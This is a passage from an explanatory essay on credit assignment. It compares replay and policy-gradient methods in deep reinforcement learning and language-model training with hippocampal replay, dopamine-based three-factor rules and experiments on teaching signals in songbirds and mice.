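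Prioritizing replay by error also works poorly when rewards are noisy. If the food comes at random on half the walks, the error at s5 stays near +0.5 or −0.5 however much the learner practises, so the learner keeps replaying that step even when it can learn nothing more from it. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) tries to separate this kind of error from error that practice can remove.

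*When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent agents for continuous control, such as simulated robots, still often replay stored transitions uniformly at random. Favouring recent transitions helped mainly when each transition was replayed only a few times. The shape of the bias also mattered, as a comparison of three methods that favoured recent transitions equally on average showed. One that shifted the odds smoothly across the whole buffer improved learning by 12.9% over uniform replay, while one that concentrated more sharply on recent transitions did 41.4% worse than uniform replay.

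Some deep reinforcement learning agents no longer use a replay buffer. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) describes a version of deep Q-learning that plays many copies of a game at once, which supplies the variety that random replay provided. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) explains that this version also replaces the one-step target with one that blends in later rewards through λ, as TD(λ) does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces* (2025) brings back eligibility traces for robots and small devices that have no room for a large buffer. Stored experience is therefore useful to deep reinforcement learning, but bootstrapping can work without it.

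### The buffer and the hippocampus

Researchers often present the replay buffer as an artificial hippocampus. Roscow, Chua and colleagues (2021) compare the two in *Learning offline* and find only a loose resemblance.

| | DQN's buffer | Hippocampus |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Latest million frames, oldest discarded | No known fixed limit |
| Contents | Exact copies of single steps | Compressed paths, including some the animal never took |
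| Order | Random | Forward or reverse sequences |
| Selection | Equal odds | Biased by reward, surprise and recent activity |
| Passes | About eight per step | 0.4 to 2 replays per trial of a familiar, low-reward path, up to 9 after a large surprise |

Roscow and colleagues compare the last figures for the hippocampus with the 32 transitions in one DQN batch. The brain appears to replay far less in this comparison because the units differ. A rat's trial is a whole run, while DQN draws 32 transitions for every few steps of play. A DQN that walked the corridor once would add five transitions and draw about 40. A rat that replayed the whole corridor twice would make ten backups, and one that replayed it nine times would make 45, so the amounts of replay are not far apart. The larger difference is that most detectable replays just after a trial repeat that trial, while DQN samples from its whole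 buffer.

Mixing new experience with old can protect what a network has already learned. Roscow and colleagues describe an old simulation in which a network that had learned to classify living things then learned about penguins, which swim like fish and do not fly. Training on penguins alone damaged what the network had stored about other birds, and mixing the penguins with old examples prevented the damage. A table would not need this protection, because adding an entry leaves the others unchanged. Much of what the buffer does is therefore to compensate for shared weights, which belong to the structural side of credit assignment.

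Subramanian and colleagues note that the hippocampus can also rearrange events. DQN can combine experiences too, because the value learned from one stored walk reaches another where the two cross.

### A direct path from late error to early word

Large language models handle long gaps differently because they are transformers, networks in which each position in a text draws on earlier ones through attention. For each position, the network scores every earlier position for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum of what those positions hold. In the backward pass, the error is multiplied by the same weights. If s5 puts a weight of 0.8 on the lamp at s1, an error of −1 at s5 arrives at s1 as −0.8, and it would do so however many positions lay between them, whereas the signal in the one-unit recurrent network halved at every step.

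Attention gives the error a short path back to earlier positions, but the signal can be weak. A position that spread its attention evenly over 10,000 earlier ones would send each a ten-thousandth of the error. Training also adjusts the attention scores, so attention can concentrate on the positions that help.

This is still backpropagation, so the computer must store the activity at every position until the backward pass or recompute it then. The direct path also exists only within the context, the stretch of text the model can process at once. When an agent's record outgrows that limit, some systems have the model summarize the record and continue from the summary alone. Errors after that point have no gradient path to the discarded text. The direct path also exists only during training. A deployed model with fixed weights can still attend to an early word, but no error is propagated back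 to it.

The gradient is also interrupted when the model writes its own answer. The model picks each token, a word or piece of a word, at random from the probabilities it has computed, and no gradient passes through that choice or through the checker that marks the final answer right or wrong. Attention can show how an early token influenced a later prediction, but it cannot show by itself whether that token was a good choice.

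### One score for every step

Developers solve this with the policy gradient, which raises the probability of whatever the model did in proportion to how well it turned out. The model attempts the same question several times. For each attempt, the weights move in proportion to

(R − b) × [∇log π(y₁) + ∇log π(y₂) + … + ∇log π(y_L)]

where R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, b is the average score over the attempts, and π(y₁) is the probability the model gave to the first token it picked. The factor R − b is the same for every token. Nothing resembling a value backup takes place, because the algorithm copies the final score to each step.

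Averaging over many attempts separates the steps that help from those that don't. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice. If a correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the average reward b is 0.25. Every step of a correct attempt is then credited with +0.75, and every step of a wrong one with −0.25.

| Step | Correct attempts with it | Wrong attempts with it | Total credit |
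|---|---|---|---|
| Restating the question | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Drawing an unneeded diagram | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Checking the algebra | 2 | 2 | +1 |
| Guessing a formula | 0 | 4 | −1 |

With only eight attempts, chance affects which steps get credit. If the model draws the diagram on half its attempts, both correct attempts will include it about a quarter of the time, and the useless diagram then usually gains credit. Using more attempts and more questions averages out these errors but takes more computation.

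The problem gets worse as episodes get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, puts a single answer to an easy mathematics problem at about 500 tokens and one well-known model's answers to competition problems at about 23,000 on average. Agents that browse or write code take 10 to 100 or more turns and often use 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. In an episode that long, a wrong tool call on the third turn gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

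### Finer credit over long tasks

Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, trained agents to answer questions by searching a large collection of documents. When the record of an attempt grows too long, the model writes a summary and cites the earlier turns that held the key evidence. The algorithm compares these citations across attempts at the same question. A turn cited by at least two successful attempts and no failed ones gets extra credit. A turn cited by at least two failed attempts and no successful ones can get a larger penalty. Turns cited by both kinds of attempt get no adjustment. This is close to reminding because it links the outcome to a few chosen turns, but the credit then goes through an ordinary policy gradient.

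The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the benchmark BrowseComp-Plus for models with 32 billion and 8 billion weights.

| Method | Credit | Handling of long records | 32 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | None | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| GRPO | Same for every token | None | 33.3% | 27.7% |
| GiGPO | Varies by turn | None | 38.2% | 26.1% |
| SUPO | Same for every token | Summaries | 36.9% | 32.1% |
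| ECHO | Favours turns the model selects | Keeps selected turns | 41.4% | 32.1% |
| Self-Credit | Varies by cited turn | Summaries | 47.0% | 40.6% |

Self-Credit's gain over GRPO, the standard method, overstates the effect of finer credit because Self-Credit also uses summaries. SUPO is a fairer comparison because it uses summaries but assigns credit uniformly. Self-Credit scored 10.1 points higher than SUPO with the larger model and 8.5 points higher with the smaller one. When turns were cited at random, Self-Credit's scores fell to 38.6% and 32.5%, so most of that gain depends on crediting the right turns. The test has only 83 questions, and Self-Credit's lead over ECHO with the larger model amounts to about five of them.

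Finer credit can also hurt performance. GiGPO, a 2025 method that compares actions taken in the same situation, did slightly worse than uniform credit with the smaller model here. On GAIA, a set of research questions, it scored 13.3% against 34.3% for GRPO. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *AdaStep* that such estimates can go wrong because an attempt's outcome also depends on everything that happened after the step in question. Their method relies on a step's own credit only to the extent that differences between outcomes seem to come from that step. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes step credit with whole-task credit according to how low a probability the model assigned to its own response at each step. Both papers report better results than earlier methods on simulated household and shopping tasks.

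Zhang identifies a limit that no weighting scheme removes. Suppose an agent always succeeds, and calls a certain tool only under some condition that is missing from its record. The record is equally consistent with the tool being essential and with the agent succeeding in spite of it. To find out which is true, someone has to restore the situation just before the call and try the alternative. This is sometimes possible with software, but not with an animal.

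### Replaying a model's own answers

Training of this kind normally discards each batch of answers after one update. Because producing answers takes a lot of computation, researchers have tried to bring replay back. For example, *Beyond Normalization* (2026) describes favouring recent and successful answers, while *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) reuses only stored answers that remain compatible with the current model.

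Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, show what goes wrong without such care. They saved every answer from a training run of 1,000 steps, then restarted the original model and repeated the same updates on the saved answers. The restarted model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose briefly, then fell almost to zero by step 100. On fresh answers, the part of the update that involves b averages to zero. Once the restarted model drifts even slightly from the model that produced the saved answers, that part no longer averages to zero and pushes the two models further apart.

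Sheng and colleagues then dropped the rewards and trained the model to imitate all the saved answers, right and wrong, in their original order. Its learning curve stayed within about one percentage point of the original on average. When the order was reversed, accuracy rose from 57% to 70% in the first 100 updates and then fell back to 57%, because each batch pulls the model towards the version that generated it, and the last batches came from the untrained model. Reverse order helps value backups for an unrelated reason, so neither result is evidence for or against the other.

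Training the same model on only the last batch of 4,096 answers, 0.1% of the total, brought it within a point of the final performance on three benchmarks. Most of the computing had gone into finding better answers, and learning from them took little.

### Counting experience

Lee and colleagues report that DQN needs 200 million frames, or 39 days of continuous play, to play Atari at a human level. Zimmerman's mice learned to avoid a new drink after one illness. The mice needed far less experience, but they and DQN had very different starting points.

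Mnih and colleagues' network began with random weights and received only the pixels, the score, the end-of-game signal and a list of possible actions. Much of its training went into learning to interpret the pixels. A person learning the same game has already spent years watching objects move and fall. The mouse was born with hindbrain neurons that signal illness to the part of the amygdala where new flavours leave a memory trace, and natural selection shaped that wiring over many generations. Its one-shot learning was also narrow. It did not extend to familiar drinks, and other mice needed repeated trials to link a tone with sugar.

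Prior learning also affects how much new experience a machine needs, as it did for JitRL, which began with a pretrained language model. Comparing the mouse's single lesson with DQN's 39 days therefore can't show which has the better method of assigning credit, because that would require learners that start alike. Lee and colleagues made such a comparison by keeping DQN's network and settings and changing how it computed its targets. Their agent reached the same mean score as DQN with a twentieth of the play.

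## From a value signal to the right synapses

In both versions of DQN that Lee and colleagues compared, backpropagation turned each error into changes to the weights. A brain that replays the corridor also needs a way to turn errors into changes to its synapses. Suppose a reverse replay reaches s4, where the prediction error is 0.9. Many synapses were active at that moment. Some should grow and others should perhaps shrink, but the error is the same for all of them.

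### One layer needs no backpropagation

The standard proposal for learning from dopamine is the three-factor rule:

Δw = η × δ × e

A three-factor learning rule changes a synapse's strength by Δw = ηδe, where η is a learning rate, δ is the reward prediction error and e is the synapse's eligibility trace. The first two factors, the activity of the sending and receiving neurons, set the trace. The third is a signal such as dopamine, which can be the same at every synapse in a region because each synapse multiplies it by its own trace.

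Now suppose a neuron estimates the value of a place by adding up the activity of place cells:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is the activity of place cell i and wᵢ is the strength of its connection. The place cells are fixed features, meaning that learning changes the weights but not what makes each cell fire. If y is the target, the gradient of half the squared error, ½(y − V)², for the weight wᵢ is −(y − V)xᵢ. Since y − V is the prediction error δ, a step against the gradient is

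Δwᵢ = ηδxᵢ

This is the three-factor rule, with the sending cell's activity as the trace. Backpropagation would make exactly the same change, because no layer lies between these weights and the output. If the trace also depended on how strongly the receiving neuron fired, each change would have a different size but the same direction.

Suppose each place cell in the corridor fires at 1 in its own place and at 0.5 in adjacent places. A replay begins at s5, where the prediction error is 1. With η = 0.4, the weight from the s5 cell rises to 0.4 and the weight from the s4 cell to 0.2. The value of s5 is now 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the value of s4 is already 0.4 because the two places share cells. When the replay reaches s4, the target is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the error is only 0.05.

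Replay makes the place cells fire again, so short eligibility traces are enough. If a single layer can read the values from fixed features, reverse replay and broadcast dopamine would together assign credit to the right times and the right synapses without backpropagation. *A Robotic Model of Hippocampal Reverse Replay for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested a similar mechanism in a simulated robot. Reverse replay in a network modelled on the hippocampus added a signal to the eligibility traces of a network modelled on the striatum, which made learning more stable and robust.

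Real brains may also concentrate fast learning in one layer. *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (O'Reilly, 2026) compares the hippocampal region CA1 to networks in which only the last layer of synapses learns. In CA1, long-lasting voltage changes in a cell's outer branches set up a trace that lasts several seconds, and the cell can learn rapidly from it. Inputs from the neighbouring entorhinal cortex trigger these changes, so the training signal here is not broadcast dopamine.

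Fixed features limit what such a layer can learn. Suppose food comes if the lamp was lit or a tone sounded, but not both. A layer with one cell for the lamp and one for the tone must give both a positive weight, so it predicts the most food on walks with both, which have none. Adding a cell with a negative weight that fires only for the lamp and tone together would fix this. But 20 cues that can each be on or off have over a million combinations, and a brain can't keep a cell ready for each, so at some point it has to learn which features to have.

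### What a shared signal can teach a deeper layer

The small network from the first section has two hidden units, with connections of 2 and −1 to the output, so a shared message that its answer is too low would push the second unit the wrong way. The units can still learn from it if they vary at random and the outcome is better on some occasions than others. Suppose each unit's activity shifts up or down by 0.1 on every trial, and its credit is the shift times the resulting change in the output:

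| Shift in unit 1 | Shift in unit 2 | Change in output | Credit to unit 1 | Credit to unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.3 | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.3 | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.01 | +0.01 |

The credits add up to +0.08 and −0.04, which have the same signs and proportions as the changes backpropagation made. But on half the trials the second unit gets credit of the wrong sign, because the first unit's shift had more influence on the outcome.

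This gets worse with more neurons. Suppose N neurons influence the outcome equally strongly. For any one of them, the effects of the other N − 1 are noise, and random effects of equal size add up to about √(N − 1) times one of them. The noise is therefore ten times the signal among 101 neurons and a hundred times among 10,001. Averaging over T trials divides the noise by √T, so for one neuron among 10,001, it takes about 10,000 trials to make the noise as small as the signal. Backpropagation computes every neuron's signal from a single trial. In McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*, the MIT neuroscientist Mark Harnett similarly says that signals like dopamine work but are inefficient because all neurons and synapses receive the same one.

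The policy gradient that trains language models also broadcasts one score, but to every token. Its noise grows with the number of random choices the model makes. Backpropagation works out how each weight affected those choices, so the number of weights doesn't add to the noise in the same way.

### How songbirds learn from a broadcast signal

A young zebra finch learns its song by trial and error, varying it slightly each time and keeping the variations that bring it closer to a remembered song. This is a particularly demanding case of credit assignment, according to the summary in Situational Intelligence's *Millisecond-scale, single-neuron credit assignment in a songbird* (2026). *What Is the Role of Thalamostriatal Circuits in Learning Vocal Sequences?* describes models in which three signals meet at neurons in the bird's basal ganglia, the structures that include the striatum. The region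 HVC signals the current moment in the song, the region LMAN signals the variation the bird is trying, and dopamine signals how well it went. If HVC and LMAN inputs coincide and dopamine rises, the synapse from HVC grows, making the bird more likely to repeat that variation at that moment.

*An anatomical substrate of credit assignment in reinforcement learning* shows how one neuron could keep these inputs apart. In a simulation based on a complete three-dimensional reconstruction of such a neuron, HVC inputs arrive on the heads of its spines, the small bumps that receive most synapses, and LMAN inputs arrive directly on the branch. If the LMAN input comes about 15 milliseconds after the HVC input, it lets calcium flood into the spine and starts an eligibility trace. This is the three-factor rule in a single layer, with moments in the song as the fixed features. Neuroscientists suspect that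 changes at these synapses come first and that later circuits then make them permanent. Schreiner, Brudner and colleagues (2026) examine this hypothesis in *A synaptic locus of song learning*.

*Driving Temporally Precise Learning in Individual Premotor Neurons using Closed-Loop Neurofeedback* (Scherrer, MIT doctoral thesis, 2025) provides the most precise test. Scherrer recorded LMAN neurons while a bird sang, picked one arbitrarily, and played a burst of noise depending on how active that neuron was in a chosen 10-millisecond window. Every bird learned to raise or lower the neuron's activity in that window, by as much as 200 spikes a second, with a precision of about one millisecond. Neighbouring neurons whose activity was not correlated with the feedback did not change.

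A signal shared by all the neurons predicts the same result, so the experiment does not show that the bird's brain sends each neuron its own error signal. Over many songs, the chosen neuron's variations coincide with the noise bursts and its neighbours' variations do not, so the neighbours' credit averages out to zero. The result does require precise wiring, because the learned change has to return from the basal ganglia to the chosen neuron. The experiment was an unusually easy case for a shared signal, since the outcome depended on a single neuron. In ordinary song, many neurons affect the sound at once, and each adds random variation to the others' credit.

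Dividing the brain into groups with separate signals would reduce this noise. *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds* found that a burst of noise acted as a punishment in vocal learning but attracted the birds to a place, while a flashing light drove them from a place and apparently did not affect their song. If 10,000 neurons formed ten groups, each with a signal reflecting only its own performance, the noise would fall by a factor of about three, which helps but is far less than one signal per neuron would achieve.

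### The objections to backpropagation in a brain

Backpropagation would give each neuron its own signal. Neuroscientists' three main objections to it concern the feedback weights, the timing of the error signal and the storage of past states.

In the small network, the error reaches the hidden units through the same weights, 2 and −1, that carry their activity forward. A synapse passes signals in one direction, so a brain would need a second set of connections with matching strengths. The match may not need to be exact, though. Suppose both feedback weights are 1. The first update moves the second input weight the wrong way, from 1 to 1.1, but the output still improves from 0 to 0.24. It reaches 0.46 after two updates and 0.63 after three, while exact backpropagation reached 0.625 after one. By the third update, the second output weight has risen from −1 to −0.75, closer to its feedback weight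 of 1. Larger networks can learn with random feedback because their forward weights gradually align with it in this way. The brain might also learn to match the two sets of weights. *From brains to AI*, published by the European brain research platform EBRAINS, describes a 2024 study showing that cortical synapses could use neural noise to learn to mirror one another locally.

Feedback can also make dopamine more informative. In *Recurrent neural networks that learn multi-step visual routines with reinforcement learning*, every unit has a partner in a second network. When the network picks an action, activity spreads backwards from that action through the partners until it settles. Each partner's activity measures how much its unit influenced the choice. In the small network those influences are 2 and −1. Multiplying them by a broadcast prediction error gives the same signals as backpropagation.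 So dopamine could signal how good the outcome was, while feedback identified the neurons responsible. This rule uses only local information, but it needs the extra network, whose connections have to mirror the originals.

The timing objection is that backpropagation runs a network in two separate phases, one for activity and one for errors. A brain receives input all the time, and its neurons would have to keep errors from interfering with what they represent.

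### Errors as changes in activity

Lillicrap and colleagues show how neurons could signal errors without a separate set of error cells. Suppose the small network outputs 0, and something then moves that output a tenth of the way to the target, to 0.1. Feedback through the weights 2 and −1 changes the hidden units by +0.2 and −0.1. Each input weight changes by the sending unit's activity times the change in the receiving unit, so the two weights move by +0.2 and −0.1, exactly as in the first section. If a unit's response follows a curve, the extra input passes through that curve, which multiplies the change by the slope, as backpropagation does. The same step can then repeat one layer down.

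The derivation relies on matching feedback weights. It also assumes that when nothing changes the output, feedback exactly recreates the activity already in the layer below, which a network with a single output couldn't do. Lillicrap and colleagues think spikes are not much of an obstacle, because a synapse could compare the receiving neuron's firing rate just before and just after an incoming spike. The estimate would be noisy, but gradient learning tolerates noise as long as it is unbiased.

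O'Reilly builds a theory of the whole neocortex on the same idea. In this theory, the cortex predicts what will happen next and then receives the outcome, in a cycle of about 200 milliseconds. In the first half, connections from many cortical areas produce a prediction in the pulvinar, part of the thalamus. In the second half, strong inputs from lower cortical areas replace this prediction with what happened. Because connections between cortical areas run both ways, the change spreads through the network. A neuron that should have been more active becomes more active, and its synapses strengthen. In O'Reilly's account, each synapse detects the change through two competing enzymes. One responds quickly and so reflects the outcome, while the other responds slowly and still reflects the prediction.

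He cites a 2026 experiment by Jang and colleagues that tested the synaptic part. They drove pairs of connected neurons in a laboratory preparation at one rate for 100 milliseconds and then at the same or another rate for the next 100, ten times over:

| First 100 ms | Second 100 ms | Effect on the synapse |
|---|---|---|
| 25 spikes a second | 50 | Stronger |
| 50 | 25 | Weaker |
| 25 | 25 | No net change |
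| 50 | 50 | No net change |

The classic alternative, in which synapses grow when both neurons are very active, predicts the largest growth in the last row. The experiment is good evidence for a synapse that responds to change. It doesn't show that the change in a living cortex carries a useful error, which depends on the feedback connections. O'Reilly's larger conclusion, that this theory is the only one that works at every level from computation to chemistry, is deliberately provocative. The theory's cycle lasts 200 milliseconds, so by itself it explains only where credit goes. Assigning credit for an outcome half a minute later would still need a memory.

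### Opposite signals for opposite neurons

To test whether neurons receive different teaching signals, an experimenter has to know which way each neuron should change, and in an ordinary task nobody knows this. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, solved this problem by making the task depend directly on the activity of neurons they chose. They picked two groups of four or five neurons in the retrosplenial cortex of mice. The more active the first group was relative to the second, the further a striped pattern on a screen turned towards a target angle, where the mouse earned a reward. The groups therefore had opposite effects on success, like the two hidden units in the small network.

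Six mice learned the task. The researchers recorded each neuron near its cell body and in its distal dendrites, the far branches where feedback from other areas arrives. The two signals usually rose together, but the dendritic signal was sometimes larger or smaller than the cell body's activity would predict. The researchers used this difference to measure the extra input to the dendrites. When the pattern was turning towards the target, the extra input was larger in the first group and smaller in the second, and the reverse was true when it was turning away. This held in all six mice, and also when the researchers compared only neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both situations. A single broadcast signal would have changed the extra input in the same direction in both groups.

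They then used light to activate inhibitory neurons that quiet these dendrites. The opposite signals disappeared and the mice failed to learn. The study, published in *Nature* in February 2026, is the best evidence so far for teaching signals tailored to individual neurons. It is stronger than the songbird experiment because the researchers measured the signals themselves as well as what the neurons learned.

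But quieting the dendrites removes everything they contribute, so the mice might have lost something other than a teaching signal. Francioni and colleagues leave open where this dendritic activity comes from and how much of it serves moment-to-moment computation. The extra input also tracked whether the error was growing or shrinking, not how large it was, so it differs from both the error signal in standard backpropagation and O'Reilly's difference between prediction and outcome. The pattern on the screen gave the mice continuous feedback, so the task barely tested learning across a delay.

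### Learning across time without a stored past

The objection about stored states applies to backpropagation through time. Lillicrap and colleagues suspect that the cortex instead uses eligibility traces, or that it stores recent patterns of activity in quick, temporary synaptic changes and can retrieve a relevant pattern directly. The second idea is close to reminding.

Eligibility propagation, or e-prop, is a well-known method of the first kind. Every synapse keeps a trace as the network runs, and direct feedback connections carry output errors to the neurons. A spike temporarily changes the neuron's outgoing synapses, so a network can hold a memory in them. Diaz and Hesse (2026), in *Local credit assignment through short-term synaptic states in spiking networks*, found that e-prop can learn to read such a memory but not to write it, because its traces leave out this effect. They added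 a second trace for it. On a task that required linking a cue to a later response, accuracy rose from chance to 0.95, compared with 0.96 for backpropagation through time. On a version of the lamp-or-tone problem with a delay, e-prop again stayed at chance, while the new method reached 0.96 and backpropagation through time reached 0.99.

Haider, Ellenberger and colleagues (2025), in *Backpropagation through space, time and the brain*, start from the constraint that a synapse can only use information present at its own location at that moment. The full theory appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2026 and, according to EBRAINS, relies on the ability of cortical neurons to anticipate their own near-future output. A neuron's voltage lags behind its input, but the neuron can make up for the lag if its firing also reflects how fast the voltage is rising. Errors can then arrive at the same time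 as the activity they concern, and local rules closely approximate backpropagation through time without backward replay. The researchers are still looking for signs of this in brain data. They have in mind patterns that unfold continuously, namely speech, music and movement, and it is unclear whether the theory could carry credit across a long, empty delay.

If that theory is right, the brain doesn't need replay to learn through time. *Replay as a basis for backpropagation through time in the brain* (Cheng and Brown, 2023) proposes nearly the opposite, that the brain learns through time by using replay. Its network is reversible, meaning it can compute its previous state from its present one. For example, the state of the one-unit network that remembered the lamp halved at every step, from 1 at s1 to 0.0625 at s5. Doubling it at each step backwards gives 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so the network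 can recover its earlier states in the order backpropagation through time needs them, without having stored them.

As the network runs backwards, backpropagation through time would carry the error back too, using each recovered state in place of a stored one. But each backward step also doubles any inaccuracy in the state. An inaccuracy of 0.01 at s5 would grow to 0.16 by s1, and neurons are noisy. If new input arrived during the episode, the network would also need that input again to undo its effect. A reversible network therefore needs a design that limits these inaccuracies, as well as some memory of the episode.

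Cheng and Brown's model has two recurrent networks, a cache that learns an episode in one go and a consolidator that slowly learns what many episodes have in common. Forward and backward replay between waking experiences carries information from one to the other, without a separate store of past states. The journal version, *Replay as a Basis for Backpropagation Through Time in the Brain* (2025), reports that the model outperformed a local learning rule with random feedback and a network in which only the output layer learns. The model also learned a simulated version of a maze task in which rats must alternate between two arms after a delay. Reich and colleagues' network suggests that one circuit can produce the forward and backward replay Cheng and Brown's model needs, although the network's faster replays were less stable.

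Reverse replay can carry value back over a remembered path without any gradient, but in Cheng and Brown's model the same backward sequence is a step in computing a gradient. We therefore can't tell from a recording of place cells firing in reverse order which of the two is happening.

The two accounts do differ in what should travel with the sequence. A value backup carries one number for each place, the same for every neuron involved, while backpropagation through time needs a separate error for each neuron, positive for some and negative for others. The animal would also learn different things. Value backups can never credit the lamp at s1, but a gradient would reach the weight from the lamp and change it so that the lamp left a stronger trace in the network's memory on the next walk. Researchers have already trained mice to control chosen hippocampal neurons through a brain-computer interface.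 Recording the dendrites of such neurons during replay, as Francioni and colleagues did in the cortex during the task, would directly test for signals of opposite sign in different neurons.

### How far local rules have scaled

Diaz and Hesse's method comes within a few points of backpropagation through time, but on small tasks. Cheng and Brown tested on benchmarks and a simulated maze, and O'Reilly simulated laboratory-style cognitive tasks. Al Mubasher and Awad find that even among spiking networks, which resemble the brain more closely than most, the versions that scale use a smoothed form of the gradient rather than the plasticity rules biologists have measured.

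O'Reilly argues from this that the cortex must approximate backpropagation, since nothing else has trained highly capable networks. The inference is reasonable, but the evidence for it partly reflects the hardware. Al Mubasher and Awad point out that today's chips suit large batches of dense arithmetic and handle scattered local updates inefficiently. A learning rule can therefore perform worse on a graphics processor for reasons that have little to do with how well it assigns credit, and those reasons need not apply to a brain. The evidence would be stronger if a local rule fell further behind as networks grew, even when both methods had the same experience and unlimited computing time.
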